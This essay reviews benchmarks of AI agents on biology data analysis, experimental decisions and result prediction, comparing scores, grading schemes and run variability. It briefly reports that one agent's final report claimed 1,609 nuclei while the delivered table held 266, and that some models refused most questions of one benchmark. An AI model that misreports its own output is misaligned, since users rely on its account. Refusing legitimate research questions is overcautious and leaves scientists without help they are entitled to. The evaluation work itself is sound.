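The agent gets 27 image stacks, about five gigabytes in all. Each stack is a series of optical slices through the cells, 0.2 micrometres apart, with one colour for DNA and another for the protein. The agent has to:

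1. subtract the background light
2. outline every nucleus in three dimensions
3. find the puncta and count them in each nucleus
4. write a table with one row per nucleus.

The scoring program pairs each nucleus in the table with a reference nucleus within 5 micrometres and compares their counts. It scores any unpaired nucleus as a complete error, whether the agent missed it or invented it.

Here is how two runs with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out:

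| | Published reference | CopilotJ | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei | 2,062 | 266 | 1,572 |
| Mean puncta per nucleus, tumour's version | 36 | 94 | 1.2 |
| Order of the three versions | – | wrong | right |
| Outcome score | – | 0.00 | 0.02 |

CopilotJ merged neighbouring nuclei into large blobs, but its final report gave 1,609 nuclei because its last check had counted a different file from the one it delivered. The agent had also drawn its outlines over all 27 stacks. Those images would have exposed the mistake, but it never looked at them. Its table showed more than twice as many puncta in one of the mutants as in the tumour's version, while the reference showed about a third fewer.

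Codex found most of the nuclei and used a standard method, but it accepted only isolated spots and discarded the dense clusters that held most of the puncta. It chose its cut-offs for brightness and size once and never checked them against the images.

The two scores are almost the same, but the Codex results would be more useful to a biologist who wanted to know whether the mutations reduce clumping. Codex correctly found that they do but exaggerated the effect, reporting a reduction of about 91% for the mutant with the fewest puncta, while the reference counts give 67%. The CopilotJ table would lead the biologist to the wrong conclusion.

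The reference is also open to question because it comes from another program, PunctaTools, which has its own rules for what counts as a spot. These rules are partly conventions of the field, and so an example of Collins's collective knowledge. But a thirtyfold difference is hard to explain by convention alone. An analyst who looked at a few of the images would probably have lowered the cut-offs.

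### Expert instructions and repeated runs

If agents fail because they lack an expert's know-how, written advice from an expert should help. Pan and colleagues tested this by comparing brief and detailed instructions for two models on DeepSeek Harness. In a task on cultured human cells, for example, the brief instructions described the stains and requested an outline of each cell and its nucleus. The detailed instructions gave the colour to use for each outline, and included advice to grow each cell's outline outwards from its nucleus and a note that the reference included the nucleus in the cell.

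The detailed instructions raised the mean score by 0.01 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, and by less than that for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on individual tasks changed much more, moving up or down by an average of 0.21 for V4-Flash and 0.11 for Sol. V4-Flash's score rose from 0.32 to 0.94 for tracking bacteria but fell from 0.83 to 0.42 for counting cells.

Claude Opus 5 scored 0.97 on the bacteria task with only the brief instruction, so the expert's advice seems to have given the weaker model something that the stronger one already had. The advice did not help on the tasks that every agent failed, so missing instructions were probably not the main obstacle. The agents may instead have failed because they did not do what an analyst does while following instructions, such as look at an intermediate result and change a setting.

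Some of these differences in score are due to chance. Across the six agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of agent–task pairs. Variation between repeat runs accounted for six times as much of the spread in scores as the choice of agent did. When agents were judged by their best run on each task, five of the six scored within 0.04 of one another, but their worst runs were up to 0.18 apart.

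An agent's best run shows what the agent can do, but a laboratory usually has only one run, or several without knowing which is best. Comparing repeated runs would reveal an unstable result but not a mistake that every run makes, and every run did badly on the bright spots.

### Why good procedure did not reveal the right results

Pan and colleagues looked for a way to recognise a correct result without the reference answer. Besides the outcome score, they gave each run a process score for how well the agent had carried out and documented the analysis. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the agent's code, reports and figures against an expert-written checklist of 49 to 75 yes-or-no items, depending on the task. Compared with minor items, major items counted twice as much and critical items three times as much.

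The process score correlated only weakly with the outcome, at 0.29, and accounted for about 8% of its variation. Without the runs that scored close to zero, the correlation fell to 0.09.

An unreliable judge could have caused this, so a cell biologist assessed 20 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The biologist and the model agreed on 87% of the items that both had decided (kappa 0.67). But the biologist's process scores predicted the outcome no better than the model's did (correlation −0.03). With only 20 runs, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.4. Still, five of those runs had outcome scores below 0.1, and the biologist gave all five process scores between 0.74 and 0.82.

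The structure of the checklist explains much of this. A single major item is worth roughly 2% of the process score, while one bad cut-off can ruin the whole measurement, as it did for Codex. The checklist also measures presentation more than accuracy. In the biologist's assessment, runs failed only 4% of the critical items but 44% of the minor ones, which include colour bars and figure legends. Two runs could therefore have quite different process scores because one had tidier figures. Some items also check only the choice of method. For example, a run can pass the item on using a method that can separate touching cells, even though the method may have failed on these particular images.

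The time an agent took was no better a guide to its score. When three runs of the same agent received different scores, the longest run scored highest in 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

A person could still have caught these errors. CopilotJ's report gave 1,609 nuclei, but counting the rows in its table would have shown 266. In another failed run, DeepSeek Harness stopped after about three minutes with a message that it would continue, and it never produced the required table. Software can detect this failure by looking for the file. Codex's mistake was subtler, but someone comparing its spots with the original images would have had a good chance of noticing the missing clusters. Such checks examine the result directly and help decide when a model should hand a case to an expert.

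### Do models check the measurement?

The biologist's assessment includes direct evidence on the second task. In 16 of the 17 runs where the biologist could tell, the agent had not checked for saturated pixels before measuring brightness. In all eight runs where saturated pixels should have been left out of the averages, the agent had included them. Saturation hid the extra tubulin in Bell's western blot. It may have done little harm here because the images came from published studies, but an agent that doesn't look for saturation would also miss it in a bad image.

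A test on working instruments came closer to the problem of measurements that go wrong without warning. In *AI Scientists' Last Exam*, a project led by four universities and described in the same DeepTech深科技 article, researchers connected seven models to automated laboratories, where the models mixed solutions to reach a target such as a particular colour. In some runs, the researchers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong volumes partway through. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs.

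Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that the system had changed, as a careful chemist would. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi also noticed the mismatch but attributed it to noise, and never recovered. The tests used simple solutions rather than living cells, so the faults were probably easier to spot than they would be in most biological experiments.

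The same project included a task on reading spectra, which show how much light a sample absorbs at each wavelength. The models had to use the spectra to work out pKa values, which describe how readily a substance gives up hydrogen ions. The best model passed 12 of 18 attempts and the worst passed 2. Some failures came from inaccurate estimates, and others came from getting the number of pKa values wrong.

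### Questions with files attached

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, covers much more than raw data. 173 scientists with industry experience wrote its 750 tasks, just over half of which come with web links or attached files such as figures, tables and DNA sequences. Graders award points for individual claims, calculations and decisions, about 25 per task, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

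GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with attached files or links. The general model GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%. Rosalind's lead was about 15 points on text-only tasks and 6 points on tasks with files or links, so most of its improvement was in reasoning about information that someone had already put into words.

The gap alone does not measure the difficulty of reading files, because the two groups contain different questions and those with files may be harder in other ways. When OpenAI examined the failures, it found that models had trouble extracting information from complex figures and long sequence files and using it in the answer. Rosalind also passed only 14.8% of the tasks that required a number. Strict marking accounts for part of this low pass rate, since a small calculation error can fail an answer, but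 a slightly wrong number would often be a problem in a laboratory too.

OpenAI accepted a task only if its answer could be verified or at least 90% of expert reviewers agreed on it. This rule makes the scores more trustworthy but excludes the cases on which experts disagree, where a second opinion would be most useful.

Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, which is unrelated to the LabBench of Reilly and colleagues, makes it easier to see what reading a file adds. It has questions about figures and tables from papers, each in three versions. The model gets an image of the figure or table, or the whole paper as a PDF, or neither, in which case it has to find the source itself. The best scores on the leaderboard in August 2026 were:

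| What the model gets | Figures | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 66% | 95% |
| The whole paper | 64% | 88% |
| Neither | 43% | 70% |

When given the image, the best models answered nearly all the table questions correctly but still got about a third of the figure questions wrong. Scores were about 21 points lower for figures and 18 points lower for tables when models had to find the right source than when they were given the whole paper. Unlike these published figures, a raw gel has no caption and may have a smear across the lane that matters.

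### Scores for newer models

Most of these results describe models that have since been replaced. In August, the newest models on the LABBench2 leaderboard were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) introduced a successor to the model that had the 17-point gap on LifeSciBench. Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra outscored by 23 points on BioBasicsBench. They also ran every model at medium reasoning effort, and a typical run took 7 to 32 minutes of the four hours available. A newer model that worked for longer and looked at its own images would probably do better, particularly at avoiding failures such as unchecked cut-offs.

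It is uncertain how much better experts would do, because BIABench has no human scores. Pan and colleagues assume that experts could score close to 1, since the reference answer is each study's own result. That seems optimistic, given how differently 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. An expert who had never seen the published analysis might also define the bright spots differently and lose points for it.

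Newer models still have trouble with raw records. In tests based on one laboratory's files, Reilly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra met 45% of the criteria for reading quantities and 37% of those for spotting confounding factors and poor data. Claude Opus 5.5 met 42% and 52%, respectively.

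## Tests on drawing conclusions and choosing the next experiment

A colony count has one right answer, but messy data often support several defensible conclusions, and a laboratory usually has more than one sensible next experiment. Test developers therefore have to decide what to mark as correct. They have tried four kinds of ground truth: the known causes behind simulated data, established facts about a real sample, the results of a published analysis, and the decision a laboratory made at the time.

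### Simulated data

GeneBench-Pro has 129 problems, mostly from genetics and neighbouring fields. In each, the agent receives a short description of an experiment, some faulty data files and a quantity to estimate, and has to choose the method itself. Reviewers told OpenAI that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, while Li and Ho estimate 10 to 40.

The benchmark grew out of GeneBench, which had 103 problems. Li and Ho dropped three, redesigned 54 and added 29. They simulate all the data, so they can test each problem by running plausible but wrong analyses and confirming that these miss the reference answer by a clear margin. They also check that small differences in cut-offs do not matter. The reference answer is the one a correct analysis would recover from the files. This answer can differ from the value used in the simulation. For example, if a simulated coin has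 an even chance of landing heads but does so 53 times in 100, the right estimate is 0.53.

Simulation left some questions of method open. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two because of fatal flaws. They corrected another because its reference solution had implemented a standard genetic method wrongly, so an agent that used the method properly would have failed. The other 47 problems in the final set had no outside review, but hidden flaws in them are unlikely to explain the low scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them (34.1%) than on the reviewed ones (25.7%).

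Overall, Sol passed 28.7% of the time in June 2026, or 31.5% in Pro mode, which spends more computation on each answer. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another company, passed 16.0%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 37.1% for the new model and 32.3% for Sol. OpenAI does not explain why Sol's score had risen since June, so comparing the two September figures is safer. OpenAI left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions.

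Astra leads Sol by about 5 points here, compared with 23 on BioBasicsBench, so the newer model seems to have improved much more at everyday readouts than at long chains of inference. OpenAI suggested in June that GeneBench-Pro might be saturated by the end of the year. It has since released another model (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so 37.1% may no longer be the best score.

### From a warning sign to a changed analysis

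Li and Ho illustrate the problems with a screening test for an invented gene, DRX1. A child can have the condition only if both biological parents carry a faulty copy of the gene, and then the chance is one in four. One parent, who has African ancestry, has tested negative. The other comes from a list of potential partners. The agent has to estimate the remaining risk to a child from tables of screened adults, partners, control samples, tested DNA sites and raw measurements. It needs to:

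1. **Decide who is a carrier.** One of the faults is a deletion, and similar DNA elsewhere in the genome can produce a signal that looks like it. Some markers also travel together on one copy of the chromosome and should count once.
2. **Work out how many carriers the test misses.** The controls show that this depends on ancestry, batch and type of fault. The test is poor at finding the deletion in people of African ancestry.
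3. **Estimate how common carriers are among the partners.** Only some partners have test results, and they are not typical of the whole list.
4. **Combine the results.**

The correct answers are a 3.96% chance that the parent who tested negative is a carrier and a 0.277% chance of an affected child. These imply that about 28% of the partners are carriers, because 0.0396 × 0.28 × 1/4 is about 0.00277.

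An example shows how much the second step matters. Suppose 200 people in 1,000 are carriers and the test gives no false positives. If it finds 95% of carriers, 10 carriers and 800 non-carriers test negative, so someone with a negative result has a 10/810, or 1.2%, chance of being a carrier. If it finds only 85%, the chance is 30/830, or 3.6%. An agent that uses the test's average performance across everyone could calculate 1.2% when the correct figure is 3.6%, and careful work on the later steps would not correct the error.

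According to Li and Ho, agents often notice a warning sign, clean up the data around it and then continue with the analysis they had planned. In their clearest example, the agent has to estimate how much each copy of a genetic variant changes a protein's level, using measurements of six peptides (fragments of the protein) in 192 samples. GPT-5.5 discarded four faulty reference runs, corrected for differences between plates and averaged the six peptides. Sol did similar cleaning, but it also checked how each peptide changed with the number of copies of the variant and left out two that did not follow the others.

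That was the right decision because the variant in this problem affects the measurement of some peptides as well as the amount of protein. If four peptides rise by 0.2 units per copy of the variant and a technical error makes the other two fall by 0.4, the average change across all six is zero, which hides the real effect.

There is fairly little evidence for this gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Li and Ho read the models' own accounts of selected runs, and the account they quote from GPT-5.5 does not mention the two odd peptides. The model may never have looked for them. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed problems for OpenAI, thought most of the agents failed on discrepancies in the data and were not cautious enough about them. The agents that measured brightness in BIABench without checking for saturated pixels had the same fault. Failing to notice problems is probably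 still part of the difficulty, at least for weaker models.

Sol's mistakes tend to recur. A typical GeneBench-Pro problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice would change the answer. A model that got each of these right 81% of the time, independently, would pass about 28% of attempts, close to Sol's average, and would fail all ten attempts on only about 4% of problems. Sol failed all ten attempts on 46% of the problems and passed another 30% at least half the time. Some problems are harder than others, but a difference this large suggests that Sol often repeats the same wrong choice. Comparing repeated runs would therefore miss many of these errors, as it would have with the bright spots in BIABench.

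A simulation can also give a model the results of experiments it chooses. SciGym puts a model in a simulated biology laboratory, where it designs and runs experiments to uncover a hidden mechanism. The evaluators know the mechanism exactly and control the noise. But Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) notes that it is unclear how closely success in a simulated laboratory corresponds to success on real data. Li and Ho accept a similar limit, since they did not try to reproduce the scale or poor documentation of real studies.

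### Known facts about real samples

BioMysteryBench uses real data, but its questions cover only facts that someone can establish independently. Examples include which gene researchers had disabled in a set of samples, and which virus had infected a patient when a separate laboratory test had already identified it. Question writers also had to show that the data contained the relevant signal. Showing that a known signal is present is easier than finding it from scratch, so a question can have a reliable answer even if no expert can work it out.

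Anthropic asked up to five experts to try each question. At least one expert solved 76 questions, and none solved the other 23, not counting four that Anthropic removed as faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions experts had solved and 23.5% on those they had not. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, reached 30% on the unsolved questions. Opus 4.6 also scored 81% on CompBioBench, a similar set of 100 tasks from the drug companies Genentech and Roche.

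Anthropic concludes that current models are on a par with human experts at these problems. The comparison is difficult because the experts are credited with solving a question if any one of up to five people got it right. They solved 76 of the 99 questions (77%) by that standard. Opus 4.6 would have got about 65% right on average with a single attempt at each question, and one expert might well have done worse than that. The experts score zero on the second group by definition, because it contains only questions that none of them solved, but a different five might have solved a few.

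Anthropic found that two main advantages explained Opus 4.6's correct answers in the second group. It could combine its analysis with facts remembered from a huge number of papers, whereas a person would have had to search several databases. When it was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on.

Many of these successes did not repeat. Each model tried every question five times. Of the questions in the first group that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four tries. In the second group, that share fell to 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. Together with its average score, these percentages imply that it solved nine of the second group's 23 questions at least once, four of them reliably. These counts are small, but the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped even further, from 75% to 22%.

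A likely explanation is that the model could narrow down the possible answers but not identify the right one. Suppose the data leave five candidates and the model picks one at random. Over five tries, it has a 67% chance of being right at least once, but less than a 1% chance of being right four times or more. Anyone who saw only a successful try would think the model had worked out the answer. Anthropic's scores average over all five tries, so one lucky try doesn't count as a full success. In a laboratory, an answer that changes from run to run would be a reason to ask a person.

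Using established facts also limits the questions BioMysteryBench can include. Researchers usually know which gene they disabled and want to find out what disabling it did and how sure they can be. The benchmark tests whether a model can find a faint signal and identify its source, which is part of drawing a conclusion, but the model does not have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support one. A question that neither people nor models ever solve may also be impossible or just very hard.

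### Published analyses

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 20 tasks in which an agent rebuilds the analysis of a computational biology paper. The agent gets the raw data, the research objective and a plan of the methods, and a program compares its outputs with the published ones. Of the 138 outputs, 56 come directly from the raw data, such as tables of how much RNA each gene produced. Another 38 are three or more stages further on, such as lists of the biological pathways most affected.

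The tasks average 67 gigabytes of raw data each. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the largest attempt ran for 24 hours and cost $525.

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score on Edison Advances' *BixBench3* (2026), 0.48, which means it reproduced just under half of the outputs in a typical task. At the end of November, Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.502. The top ten models were within about 0.06 of each other and the benchmark has only 20 tasks, so their order doesn't mean much.

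Scores fell in the later stages of an analysis, but much less than they would have if each stage failed independently. Averaged over the 13 models in the August test, outputs taken directly from the raw data scored 0.30, and those at least three stages on scored 0.24. With independent failures, a model that got half of the first-stage outputs right would get only about an eighth of the third-stage ones right. Agents that managed the early stages seem to have managed most of the later ones too.

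Many of the low scores came from runs that broke down altogether. Koch had a language model review each run, and it found that agents in the worst quarter stopped early or repeatedly retried a failed step at about twice the usual rate. Of the 65 best runs, one stopped early and none got stuck retrying a failed step. These are faults in how the agents operate software, and better models have largely overcome them.

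With this kind of ground truth, an agent that uses a valid alternative method could produce different outputs and lose marks, so each task has to specify the methods. Koch acknowledges that BixBench3 measures how well agents carry out a plan, not whether they can decide which analyses are worth doing.

GLM 5.2, an open model from China, scored 0.463 on BixBench3, almost the same as Sol's 0.480. On GeneBench-Pro, where the agent has to choose the method, GLM passed 4.6% and Sol passed 28.7%. All-or-nothing marking exaggerates this gap, because moderate differences at each of six decisions compound, and the two benchmarks use different data. Even so, a model's ability to carry out someone else's analysis seems to be a poor guide to its ability to choose one.

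### A laboratory's own decisions

Reilly and colleagues at the company Gamow Labs built LabBench from 20 decision points in real drug discovery and genomics records. The agent sees the records without the laboratory's interpretation or decision and has to commit to a next step. The researchers then mark its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the real decision.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, though Astra typically took 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. All five agents failed to meet the same 182 of the 406 criteria.

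Across all the agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that involved identifying what something was and 21% on those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first, and the best agent met only 9% of those on experimental design. Reilly and colleagues write that agents "excel" at interpreting earlier experiments. That overstates a 47% pass rate, but the agents were clearly better at interpreting than at choosing.

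The evidence on design is limited, however, because only 61 of the criteria belong to tasks that ask for a design. Each task has 20 or more criteria, so these come from about three tasks. Criteria in the same task are also likely to be met or missed together, since an agent that picks the wrong experiment will probably lose the marks for its details as well. Astra did better on the 23 criteria about core decisions, meeting 52%. Most of the 20 tasks ask for an analysis of existing data, so many of these decisions were probably about what the data showed.

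### What one sentence changed

Low scores might mean that the criteria were unreasonable. To test this, Reilly and colleagues took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each request. The sentence pointed to evidence that Astra already had, without giving the answer. Astra then made the same decision as the laboratory in all five cases.

| Task | Criteria met without the hint | With the hint |
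|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments on a drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Finding candidate coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing evidence on DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

In the first task, the laboratory had tested four treatments that kill cells. Within 15 minutes, one of them strongly activated NF-κB, a signalling system that switches on many genes. The activation might have helped to kill the cells or only accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out which, but ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." This resembles the gap that Li and Ho describe, since the agents had seen the open question but did not base their plan on it.

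In the last task, the laboratory used an enzyme to cut DNA into pieces for sequencing. One set of conditions gave pieces mostly around 210 base pairs long, with few long ones. Another gave a peak at 238 base pairs but left a lot of DNA poorly cut. All five agents chose the second, apparently because they looked only at the peak. When given a hint to judge the whole range of sizes, Astra chose the first, as the laboratory had. Its total score barely rose, so it still missed most of the details around the decision.

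Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably recall it. The hints are evidence against the idea that agents fail here because the relevant biology was never written down, since each missing consideration fitted into a sentence and Astra could use it. But whoever wrote the hints had already chosen what Astra should pay attention to, and making that choice is much of what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. An experienced biologist looking at the DNA traces would probably notice the long pieces without being told.

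The experiment was also small. Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task once, using tasks they had picked because the agents failed them, and an agent's results can vary a good deal between runs even without a hint. Chance is unlikely to explain all five changes, because no agent had made any of these decisions correctly before. It is less clear whether general advice of this kind would help if a laboratory included it in every request. "Tell a cause from a bystander" suits many experiments, but it could mislead an agent when the urgent problem is a faulty assay.

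Expert advice barely changed average scores in BIABench, probably because the agents tended to fail while carrying out the analysis. A sentence about priorities is more likely to help when an agent has the right option among its choices but ranks it too low.

A test that uses a laboratory's decision as ground truth can mark a model wrong over a reasonable difference of opinion. A laboratory with enough cells might run the first- and second-ranked experiments in the same week, so their order would hardly matter. Unlike a set of old records, SciGym can show the result of the experiment a model chose, though only in simulation.

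Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it offers to produce such tasks for partners. The same caution applies to BenchBench-Protocol, a test of how well models adapt laboratory protocols, because its maker sells laboratory software.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Ground truth | What the agent has to choose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, solved by an expert | known facts | the method | 77% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
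| BioMysteryBench, solved by no expert | known facts | the method | 30% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| BixBench3 | published outputs | how to carry out a given plan | 52% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| LabBench | the laboratory's decision | the interpretation and the next step | 41% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| GeneBench-Pro | simulated data | the method at every stage | 37% (GPT-6 Astra) |

These percentages measure different things. On BioMysteryBench, an agent can sometimes recognise the answer or reach it by several routes. On GeneBench-Pro, it has to get a whole chain of decisions right to earn any credit, so an agent that goes wrong only at the last step scores the same as one that goes wrong at the first. LabBench and BixBench3 give partial credit.

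The developers also selected their questions differently. The first group in BioMysteryBench contains only questions that a person had solved. Li and Ho tested draft problems on leading models and made them harder, and Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily. A low score on a benchmark adjusted in this way partly reflects the adjustment. Which questions models fail, and how much a new model improves on an old one, are therefore more informative than the score itself.

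GeneBench-Pro has no human scores, so a low score does not mean that the models are worse than experts. Alexander Young, a geneticist at UCLA who reviewed some of the problems, thought they would challenge a graduate student working without feedback from an experienced supervisor. Experts might also fail many of them under all-or-nothing marking, given how much the teams in many-analyst studies disagreed. One person would need at least 2,580 hours to attempt all 129 problems at 20 to 40 hours each, which is more than a year of full-time work.

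## Predicting results before they are known

A biologist usually expects a particular result before an experiment ends, and that expectation affects how she treats the readout. If a drug known to lower a protein lowers it again, she will probably move on, but if a vitamin pill seems to do the same, she will first check that the samples were loaded evenly. A model that could predict results would therefore have part of what an expert uses to decide how far to trust a result.

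Prediction also avoids a weakness of many benchmarks, because no model can have memorised an unpublished result. The agents in BIABench, by contrast, may have been trained on the 16 published studies.

### How much a surprising result should count

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a result deserves. For a blot that shows a drop in a protein, it is:

P(real | drop) = P(drop | real) × P(real) / P(drop)

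P(real) is the probability, before the experiment, that the drug lowers the protein. P(drop) is the total probability of measuring a drop, whether real or false.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drugs and expects 5% of them to lower the protein. The blot shows a drop for 80% of the drugs that work and, through chance or technical error, for 10% of those that don't.

| | Drugs | Blots that show a drop |
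|---|---|---|
| Lowers the protein | 50 | 40 |
| Does not | 950 | 95 |

Only 40 of the 135 drops, or 30%, are real. If the drugs came from a family in which half were known to work, 400 drops would be real and 50 would be false. The share of real drops would then be 89%, even though the blots could look identical in both cases.

Repeating the experiment can make a surprising result much more credible. Each blot that shows a drop multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 80/10 = 8, so a second one raises them from 40:95 to 320:95, which is a 77% chance. This assumes that errors in the two blots are independent, which they aren't if the antibody also binds another protein that the drug lowers.

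Calculating the chance that a result is real requires an expectation and the assay's error rate. A model that predicts results supplies only the expectation, and mistakes in it carry through to the calculated chance. If the model predicted that 1% of the drugs work when 5% really do, the laboratory would give each drop a 7% chance of being real instead of 30%.

### How well cancer researchers predict

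Experts' predictions can be very inaccurate. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) reports a survey in which 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees forecast the results of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which was repeating experiments from prominent papers. The survey covered the first six replications that measured tumour growth in mice. Forecasters saw the original figure and had links to the original paper and the replication plan. They estimated the probability that the new result would be statistically significant in the same direction, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large as the original.

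On average, the experts gave the replications a 75% chance of reaching significance and a 50% chance of showing an effect as large as the original. Results were available for five replications by the time of the analysis, and none met either criterion. If each had an independent 75% chance of reaching significance, the probability that all five would fail to do so would be about one in a thousand.

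Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 75% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.75² = 0.56. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts averaged 0.55 for significance, much worse than always answering 50%, and 0.26 for effect size.

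Experts did not forecast more accurately on topics they knew. The researchers recruited them through papers related to the six studies, so they could compare each person's forecasts inside and outside their own area. For significance, the experts scored 0.61 on the studies closest to their work and 0.52 on the others (lower is better), although that difference could be chance. More confident forecasts were less accurate. The experts beat the trainees on significance (0.43 against 0.51, on the three studies that both groups forecast), but not on effect size. Forecasters with more highly cited work did somewhat better.

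These comparisons are weaker than they look because every replication failed. When nothing succeeds, the Brier score is the square of the forecast, so lower forecasts always score better. A researcher who answered 5% to everything without reading the papers would have had the best score in the survey. The study shows that the experts were too optimistic about these experiments, but not whether they can tell a solid finding from a shaky one, which is the skill a laboratory would want. Also, only about 6% of the invited experts took part. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In earlier work cited by Benjamin and colleagues, economists' forecasts tracked which studies replicated, but psychologists' forecasts did not.

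The experts may have been too optimistic about the original findings or about how easily they could be repeated. The replicating laboratories had trouble getting protocols and materials, and critics questioned whether they had the skill to do such experiments. Collins found the same problem with the laser. An expert who is right about the tumour may still misjudge whether another group can reproduce the readout. But the two replications whose methods drew the most criticism had the second and third highest average forecasts, so if the methods were at fault, the experts hadn't predicted this. By the end of the project, with many more results available, Rodgers and Collings (2021), in *What have we learned?*, still judged preclinical cancer research less reproducible than it should be.

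Benjamin and colleagues suggest that specialists focused on the details of each experiment and gave too little weight to how often such experiments replicate. The drug company Amgen had already reported that it could not reproduce 89% of the preclinical cancer studies it tried. Someone who used that figure to forecast an 11% chance of replication for every study would have had a Brier score of about 0.01. That score overstates how well the method works, since all five studies failed to replicate, but it fits Meehl's finding that a crude formula often does at least as well as an expert who considers each case. It is also a reason to train predictive models on experimental results rather than expert predictions.

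### BrainBench and the problem of familiarity

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, the first well-known contest between language models and biologists at predicting results. Each question paired a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered copy that gave a different result but kept the same background and methods. For example, activity in a brain region might rise in one version and fall in the other. The test-taker had to pick the real abstract.

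The neuroscientists read both versions and chose one. Researchers calculated each version's perplexity for a model and took the lower one as the model's choice, without asking it to answer in words. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make each next piece of text equally hard to predict. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up study, the real abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173, so the model picks the real abstract, and the gap of 0.714 is used as the measure of its confidence.

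The models averaged 81% and the 171 neuroscientists 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth of people who rated their expertise highest scored 66%. Extra training on neuroscience papers, which produced a model called BrainGPT, raised the score by about three points. Both the models and the people were right more often when they were confident. These models are now far out of date, so their scores matter mainly as an early sign that the published literature contains enough information to predict many new results.

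Memorisation probably does not explain the result, because the researchers looked for signs that the models had seen the abstracts before and found none. Familiarity with the literature is harder to rule out. A method that always chooses the less surprising text gets a question wrong whenever the true version is the more surprising one to the model. If 80 abstracts in 100 reported roughly what the field would have expected, a model that had learned only those expectations would score 80% and miss all 20 surprises. BrainBench's overall score can't distinguish that model from one that is right about 80% of both the surprising and the expected results.

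There is some evidence that the models did more than recognise the usual phrases. They scored much lower when given only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the description of the experiment. The models in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* were trained on scientific text that ran backwards, yet they still excelled at BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't need text to have the structure of human language. Reversed text contains the same associations between methods and findings as ordinary text, so this finding doesn't show that the models' knowledge is shallow. But it makes it less likely that they were following an argument from the background through the method to the result, as a neuroscientist might.

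BrainBench was easier than real prediction because one of the two answers was always correct, and because the abstracts described experiments that had worked well enough to publish.

### Bio-Probe and unpublished results

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the models the company released in November, includes a newer, exploratory test called Bio-Probe, which uses neither pairs nor published abstracts. According to the passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test.

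This design is better than BrainBench's for judging experiments because the model has no altered text to compare and gives a probability that a laboratory could use directly in Bayes' rule. The results are private, so the model could not get a high score by having read them.

Twenty-one results are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a model favors the correct outcome in 15 of them, or 71%. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%, so it might be an excellent forecaster or little better than chance. Another model that got 12 right could easily be just as good. Asking a model the same questions many times would show how stable its answers are, but would not add any experiments.

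If the experiments supported 14 of the 21 hypotheses, a program that always predicted support would be right 67% of the time. Such a split is quite possible, because academics mostly test ideas they already think are promising. The seven academics contributed an average of three results each, and results from one laboratory often depend on the same cells or the same underlying idea. When they do, the 21 results provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would.

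Calibration is even harder to check. If a model gives a probability of about 90% to five of the hypotheses and four turn out to be supported, the observed rate is 80%, but five results are too few to show whether the model was overconfident. Checking whether hypotheses given a 90% probability are supported about 90% of the time would take hundreds of results, including failed experiments.

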